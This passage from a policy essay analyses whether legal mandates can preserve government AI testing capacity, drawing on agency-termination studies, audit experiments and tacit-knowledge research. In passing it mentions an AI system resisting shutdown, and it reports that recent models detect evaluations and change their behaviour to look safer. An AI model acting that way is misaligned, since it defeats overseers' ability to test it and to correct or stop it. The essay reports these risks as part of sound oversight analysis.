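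Officials face no penalty for ignoring a letter like the one Representative Khanna sent in August. Committees, which Democrats will control from January 2027, can issue subpoenas, but enforcing one against the executive branch can take years. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, a former White House lawyer, in April 2019, and he did not testify until June 2021. Congress can apply pressure sooner by cutting the budget of the Secretary's own office or delaying a nominee. These measures work only if enough members care about the testing center to use them.

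### Companies and European governments

Governments have more effective tools against companies than against their own agencies. A regulator can fine a developer, suspend its license or order it to stop operating a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, for example, defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Fining a federal agency would mostly move taxpayers' money between accounts, and suspending its work would worsen the lapse in oversight. Judges can hold officials in contempt, but they usually give them several chances to comply first.

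In the European Union, the European Commission can enforce some duties of national governments. The AI Act requires each member country to give its national AI authorities adequate money and equipment, with enough qualified staff permanently available, and to report on these resources every two years. If a country falls short, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can impose fines if the country ignores the judgment. An American court would probably find "adequate" too vague to enforce, but the Commission can challenge a general failure without showing that it was harmed itself.

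The process can still be too slow to save an institution. Hungary replaced its data protection office at the start of 2012 and ended the commissioner's six-year term more than two years early. The Court of Justice ruled in April 2014 that this broke EU law, but the commissioner did not return to his post. The EU's own AI Office also has no equally independent enforcer, because it is part of the Commission. Member countries or the European Parliament could sue the Commission for failing to act, but the AI Act sets no minimum staffing level for the office.

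### Reports, notices and automatic consequences

A yearly report on capacity is cheap to produce and hard to oppose. The consumer bureau's report to Congress showed that the bureau had almost stopped bringing new cases, even though the officials who wrote the report supported the change. But agencies may not do everything a law or order requires, and outsiders may struggle to check whether they have. Gaikwad and colleagues cite a review of 45 federal AI requirements in which public records confirmed the implementation of fewer than 40 percent.

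Notice before a cut is more useful than a report afterward because it gives Congress and the employees time to respond. About 4,200 people received layoff notices during the 2025 shutdown, and those who had lost their jobs got them back after a judge blocked the layoffs. Under a September 2026 settlement, an agency that wants to allow such layoffs in a future shutdown must tell the unions 30 days ahead and publish its revised plan (Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*). An AI law could require 60 days' notice to Congress and forbid spending on the cut until the 60 days have passed. Without the spending ban, officials could skip the notice, as happened with the inspectors general.

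More people may also be able to sue to enforce a duty to publish than a duty to test. In 1998 the Supreme Court let a group of voters sue over campaign finance information they believed the law entitled them to see. If a statute required the testing center to publish its results, a researcher who needed them might have standing too, although later decisions have made standing harder to establish in such cases. Under H.R. 9363, the director "may" publish evaluations but is not required to, so the bill would not support such a lawsuit.

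An automatic consequence for understaffing can work without a lawsuit, but it matters whether that consequence permits or blocks releases. If developers could release models untested whenever the center was short of staff, officials who disliked testing would have a reason to keep it understaffed. Blocking releases until the center recovered would delay developers because of a failure they had not caused. Congress could instead require an independent evaluator to take over the testing, paid from a government reserve.

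Someone would still have to decide that a lapse had occurred. An official who caused it might never declare it, and giving the final decision to the Comptroller General would raise constitutional problems. In 1986 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Comptroller General determine automatic budget cuts, because Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office. A simpler trigger would be a fact that anyone can check, such as the center's failure to publish its quarterly staff count on time.

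## Whether legal requirements prevent the loss of capability

An agency could obey every court order about its staff, publish its staff count every quarter, and still be unable to test a new AI model. Enforcing a duty helps only if obeying it protects something useful. The case for continuity mandates depends on four premises:

1. Oversight capacity lapses because keeping it is optional.
2. A law makes the capacity costly to abandon.
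3. The people whom the law binds will comply in substance as well as on paper.
4. The capacity they keep will be the one the country needs.

The mandate works only if all four are true. If each independently had an 80 percent chance of being true, the mandate would have about a 41 percent chance of working (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Whether capacity lapses because keeping it is optional

Many lapses begin with a decision that no law prevented. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) studied US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that an agency's risk of closing was about 67 percent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office at its creation. This suggests that agencies close partly for political reasons, not only because they have finished their work or done it badly.

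Capacity can also lapse without anyone deciding to abandon it, as when a biologist takes a better-paid job or an old test stops working with new models. A law against abandoning the capacity would not prevent these lapses. A legal duty can still help by making someone responsible for noticing the gap and filling it, but it cannot supply a biologist if there are too few.

Optional capacity can also last. The US and British institutes both kept testing models for years although no statute required it.

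### Whether a law makes capacity costly to abandon

A statute seems to make an agency harder to close. By the end of 1997, the government had terminated 251 of the 426 agencies Lewis studied (59 percent, although the paper gives 62). Agencies that Congress created by statute faced about half the risk of termination of those that presidents or departments created on their own authority. Lewis reasons that closing a statutory agency takes an act of Congress, and that such an agency can more easily gain support on the committees that write laws and spending bills.

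*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) applied other statistical models to 395 agencies from the same data. Its estimates imply that an agency created by statute faces about a third of the risk of termination of one created by executive order, and about half the risk of one created by departmental order. The US testing center's origin is closer to a departmental order. *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism* (Greasley and Hanretty, 2016) followed British public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers.

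| Study | Bodies | Terminated | Effect of legal form | Effect of a change of party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | 426 US agencies, 1946–1997 | 251 | Statute roughly halves the risk | President from another party raises it by about 67% |
| Carpenter and Lewis | 395 US agencies, 1946–1997 | 227 | Statute cuts the risk to about a third of that under an executive order | President from another party raises it by about 60% |
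| Greasley and Hanretty | 723 UK bodies, 1985–2008 | 420 | Executive bodies face about half the risk of advisory ones | None found |

If a body has a 5 percent chance of closing each year, halving that risk would raise its chance of lasting ten years from about 60 percent to 78 percent.

The true effect of a statute is probably smaller than estimated. Congress may write statutes mainly for agencies that already have powerful supporters, who would have protected them anyway. Carpenter and Lewis had no measure of interest-group support, so they could not separate the effect of a statute from the effect of that support. An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found no difference in survival between statutory agencies and others, although it missed every agency that began after 1923 and closed before 1973. The American samples are also a poor match for an AI testing center, because Lewis left out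 research institutions and any office too small to be listed in the government's official manual.

These studies count organizations, but a lapse is the loss of a working ability. Libgober (2020) considers this problem of definition the main difficulty in the debate, because an agency may close while its former staff do the same work under a new legal entity. Lewis gives an example from 1995, when Republicans in Congress wanted to close three science agencies in the Interior Department. They eliminated the Bureau of Mines along with its staff and most of its work. They also ended the National Biological Service as a separate agency, but most of its people and functions moved to the US Geological Survey, which survived. Scientists who relied on the Biological Service lost much less than those who relied on the Bureau of Mines.

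### When an agency is most at risk

Carpenter and Lewis explain why an agency's risk of being closed changes as it ages. Politicians learn about an agency slowly, mostly from rare events such as scandals or safety failures. Closing it is costly and hard to reverse, so they wait until they know enough to decide. The risk should therefore start low, rise and then fall. The observed risk follows this pattern, peaking between the fifth and twelfth years, depending on the estimation method.

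The US testing center will be five years old in November 2028, the month of the next presidential election. If Congress enacted H.R. 9363 in January 2027, the statute would expire five years later, when the center was eight and in the age range when American agencies have been most likely to close. Supporters would then need a vote to renew the statute.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was high. Closing an agency costs money in the short term, and the government usually has to pay someone else to continue the work. So a budget crisis may be more likely to shrink a testing center than to close it, and none of these studies would record the shrinkage.

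In Britain, a new government with different politics did not make closures of public bodies more likely. Greasley and Hanretty suggest that parties which expect to alternate in power may keep public bodies that their rivals created, to avoid retaliation. They also suggest that public bodies may adapt to new ministers just enough to protect themselves. An AI institute that did this could keep its budget by no longer reporting what ministers dislike, but its oversight would be worse.

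### Weakening an agency from within

A president who cannot close an agency may still be able to disable it. *Structural Deregulation* (Freeman and Jacobs, 2021) describes how presidents do this by leaving posts empty, not appointing permanent leaders, ignoring the agency's experts, moving its resources elsewhere, giving it busywork and damaging its reputation. Several of these happened to the US testing center in 2026. An agency usually has to follow a public procedure to repeal a rule, and a court can review it, but structural deregulation is harder to see because each step is small and may have an innocent explanation.

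Freeman and Jacobs conclude that existing law offers little protection against the loss of agency capability. Courts generally do not treat the president as an agency under the main law for suing agencies, and that law exempts management and personnel matters from its rulemaking procedures. The civil service laws, the law on vacant posts and the law against withholding appropriated money all leave room for workarounds. The president's constitutional duty to execute the laws faithfully may include keeping agencies able to work, but it is unclear whether a court could enforce it. Freeman and Jacobs expect any effective response to come from Congress.

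The first Trump administration, for example, proposed deep cuts to the Agriculture Department's research agencies, and Congress refused. The administration then decided to move two of the agencies, the Economic Research Service and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture, out of Washington, according to WNYC's *USDA Research Agencies 'Decimated' By Forced Move*. The department gave other reasons for the move, including lower costs and better recruitment. In June 2019 it told most of the staff that their jobs would move to Kansas City and gave them about four months to decide whether to go.

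*Agency Relocations* (2022), a report from GAO, Congress's audit office, describes the effects of the moves. Many employees left, the Economic Research Service produced fewer of its main reports, and the other agency took longer to process grants. By the end of fiscal year 2021, both agencies had largely recovered in size and output, but most of their employees were new and had less experience there than the people they replaced.

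Congress had continued the funding but still lost much of the capacity for about two years. A mandate could fail in the same way. If the law protects the number of AI testers, a hostile official can still leave them without a director or cut their computing budget.

But the two agencies could recover only because they still existed. They had budgets, legal duties and vacancies to fill, so nobody had to persuade Congress to create them again. Even if a statute cannot stop a president from weakening an agency, it can make the agency much easier for the next president to rebuild.

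### Whether people comply in substance

In *Mission Improbable*, a 1999 book on planning for disasters such as nuclear war, reactor meltdowns and oil spills, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans for catastrophes that nobody knows how to manage "fantasy documents". These plans have no real chance of working, but they serve as "symbols of control, order, and stability", as the publisher's abstract puts it. The oil industry's approved spill plans before 2010 fit this description well.

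The US Postal Service, for example, had a plan for nuclear war. Guillén (2001) recounts in a book review that the plan set out who would replace whom in case of death and what transport would be available. Members of Congress examined the plan in the early 1980s and asked which survivors would be able to write letters or pay bills.

Clarke explains that experts write such plans by treating an unfamiliar disaster as a larger version of one they understand. Electricity companies regularly deal with storms, so they based their plans for nuclear accidents on what had worked after storms. An AI developer could similarly adapt its plan for a server outage to an AI system that resists shutdown, even though engineers repairing an outage can assume that the system is not working against them.

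In Clarke's account, these plans emerge from conflict among companies, regulators, courts, local governments and protesters, so they need not involve a conspiracy. A regulator needs evidence that a company is prepared, and the company needs permission to operate. A long document meets both needs, even if few of the people involved expect the plan to work.

According to Guillén, Clarke says in parts of the book that the plans hardly affect daily work, but toward the end says they make organizations less watchful and less willing to learn. Guillén suspects the second view is correct. If so, a law that produces only written plans is worse than no law, because managers who believe in the plans may neglect prevention. But Clarke does not reject all planning, and describes several disasters in which realistic plans reduced the damage.

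### When audits and exercises make a difference

An audit can also be merely symbolic. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year. Gaikwad and colleagues cite research finding that the law requires employers to follow a procedure but leaves it to other mechanisms to correct any bias. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The law largely let employers decide whether their own tools were covered, so a missing audit did not prove a violation.

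Better-designed audits can change what companies do. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under this system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

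The experiment changed several features together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Chimney emissions are also easier to re-measure than an AI model's ability to deceive its developer. Still, the experiment is unusually good evidence that the same legal duty can produce false reports under one arrangement and real improvement under another.

Exercises can reveal problems in approved plans. During the 1990s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission staged mock attacks on power plants, all of which had approved security plans. The attackers exposed serious weaknesses in nearly half the exercises, although the plants had months of notice. The commission canceled the program in 1998 and restored it after public criticism. In 2005 Congress required such exercises at least every three years, which made it much harder for the commission to drop them again.

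Finding a weakness does not guarantee that anyone will fix it. In 2016 the British government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Officials concluded that the country was not ready and made 22 recommendations, but had not finished carrying out most of them when Covid-19 arrived. An AI readiness drill could end the same way if the agency does not have to act on the results.

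### Knowledge that documents do not hold

Even an organization that complies honestly may lose some of its capability, because part of a skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). The designers used computer programs to predict how a bomb would behave, but the programs were approximations, so the designers needed judgment to know when to trust a result. They acquired that judgment by working with experienced colleagues and comparing predictions with real explosions.

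MacKenzie and Spinardi also compared how long different countries took to build a first bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three years. The Soviet Union took about four, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had supplied a detailed description of the American design. Britain took about five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. The later programs should have been faster if written knowledge were enough. The comparison is rough, because producing plutonium or enriched uranium took much of the time and neither the Soviet Union nor Britain had American resources.

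"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) concludes that if weapons designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in a limited sense be "uninvented". A later government would have the documents but would have to rediscover much of the skill.

The United States similarly lost, on a small scale, the ability to make Fogbank, the code name for a material used in some of its warheads. When the government needed more of it in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone and the records were incomplete. Workers at first failed to reproduce it, partly because the original process had relied on an impurity whose importance nobody had recorded.

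AI testers have tacit skills too. An experienced tester may recognize that a model failed because the instructions were confusing, when a beginner would conclude that the model lacked the ability. Testing software can preserve the instructions and the scoring method, but not this judgment. A mandate to keep files and software would therefore protect much less than a mandate to keep a team working.

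### Whether the capacity kept is the one needed

Nuclear weapons designers worked on a technology that changed slowly, so their old skills remained valuable, while AI testers have to maintain their skills and also replace those that become outdated. METR found in March 2025 that the length of software tasks leading AI models could complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs, had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated a doubling time of about eight months for cybersecurity tasks.

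Such growth quickly makes tests too easy. The best model METR measured in March 2025 could handle tasks that took an expert about an hour. If that length doubled every seven months, models would reach eight-hour tasks after 21 months, in December 2026. A test whose hardest task took eight hours would by then be losing its ability to distinguish between the strongest models. The simulated network attack that the American and British institutes used in July 2026 was already close to this point, because the best American models completed an average of 28.5 of its 32 steps.

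The speed of change also makes a gap in staffing more harmful. The Agriculture Department's research agencies took about two years to recover from their move. If the length of tasks AI models can do doubles every eight months, an AI testing team that took as long to recover would face models able to do tasks eight times as long as before, and its new staff could not simply resume the old work.

A test can also fail because the model recognizes it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out that recent models detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behavior, and that full access to a model's weights and training records does not solve this problem. Even testers with extensive legal access could get a reassuring result that does not predict how the model behaves outside the test.

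The same paper argues that oversight weakens most where people have to follow a system's reasoning, and less where they can intervene from outside. If so, a duty to be able to shut a model down may stay useful longer than a duty to run a particular evaluation. This is only a reasonable guess, because the paper is based on one researcher's ratings of six cases.

Mandates are hard to draft because the specific duties that American courts will enforce also go out of date fastest. A center could obey an order to run every test on its list even if every new model passes them all. A broader duty would still apply as models change but would be much harder to enforce.

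Congress could avoid much of this problem by specifying the procedure and leaving the content open. For example, the law could require an outside team to hide a dangerous ability in a recent model every six months, and require the center to look for it and publish the result. A judge could order the center to hold the exercise without deciding what counts as adequate. The outside team could make the task harder as models improved, and a center with obsolete methods would fail publicly. The exercise's value would depend on the skill of the outside team, which would need its own funding and independence from the center.

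### Objections to making capacity permanent

Mandates may lock in early mistakes. Stix (2021) argues in *Foundations for the Future* that AI institutions are hard to change once they exist and that early choices can constrain later policy. This matters more in AI than in most fields because experts disagree widely about where the technology is going. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Transformer that legislation tends to come in short spurts after long quiet periods, so a badly drafted mandate might go uncorrected for years.

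Stix also observes that governments tend to use existing institutions when change is unexpected, because this is quicker than building new ones. In an emergency, an existing testing center with flaws would be more useful than a perfect design for one. Boin et al. found that the initial design of New Deal agencies affected their survival differently at different stages, and concluded that the capacity to adapt is as important as clever design. A mandate that protects a center's purpose and funding but lets it change its methods and structure would leave it room to adapt.

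A mandate can also make people feel safer than they are. Gaikwad and colleagues describe a risk they call "legitimacy before protection", in which public inventories and plans build trust in a government's AI policy before anyone has a binding way to challenge a decision. They present this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it happened. A testing center could have the same effect if people assumed a model was safe because a government office was legally required to examine it. Publishing the results of failed drills would reduce this danger, but officials would have an obvious reason to resist.

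Keeping experts on call takes them away from other work. Suppose a country has 60 people able to lead an evaluation of a frontier model, and the law requires six organizations to keep five each available at all times. Half of them would then be on standby. If they mostly waited for emergencies, the country would have fewer people to invent better tests, and its existing tests would become obsolete sooner. The law could let standby staff do research as long as they can stop within hours, and building and breaking new tests would also be better practice than waiting.

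Finally, a mandate may protect a body that should be closed. Carpenter and Lewis explain termination partly as politicians' response to learning that an agency is ineffective or disloyal to its purpose. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, for instance, after the savings and loan crisis exposed its supervisory failures. If AI developers gained control of a testing center, a law that made it almost impossible to close would also protect their influence.

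Congress could reduce this risk by requiring that some qualified public body always be able to test frontier models, whichever organization does the testing. The law could allow the center to close only after a successor had passed the same practical test. Opponents might then try to weaken the work by reorganizing it repeatedly, so the successor would have to be ready before the old team dispersed.

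### Whether support and talent matter more

A skeptic could accept every design improvement and still think that capability depends more on political support than on mandates. Transformer describes the US center as having some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, yet it had little influence in 2026, while the British institute had much more without any regulatory powers. On this view, political support produces funding, which attracts experts whose findings earn more support, and a statute only reflects the support that existed when it was passed.

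The survival research is consistent with much of this. Statutory agencies may survive longer partly because they have supporters, and a hostile president can badly damage an agency even if its statute is sound. Talent is also hard to replace by law. A government can hire ten people within a few months, but a team that can find hidden weaknesses in a new model may take years to form.

However, support is less reliable over the years an institute needs it. Ministers or officials who favor an institute today may leave office next year, and their successors have no obligation to keep a team that depended on their enthusiasm. Transformer itself expects that establishing the center in law would help protect it from political influence, and that the added stability might help it recruit. A specialist choosing between a company and a government office has good reason to ask whether the office will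 exist in three years. A statute can therefore help a center keep the staff it depends on.

### When the argument works

The case for legal mandates is strongest when the main threat is a deliberate cut, because a law can block the cut or force officials to make it in public, where opponents can respond. Mandates work less well when staff leave gradually, and hardly at all if the country has too few experts to fill the posts.

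The duty must also be funded, and someone independent of the agency or developer must watch the capability in use. A failed demonstration must have consequences for the people responsible and be followed soon by another attempt. The law should set when the demonstration happens and what danger it concerns, while people who work with current models should choose the task.

Without these conditions, a mandate may still preserve an institution for a later government to repair. That can be enough for work that can wait two years, but it is much less useful for testing frontier models, because the next dangerous model may arrive before the new team has learned to test it.
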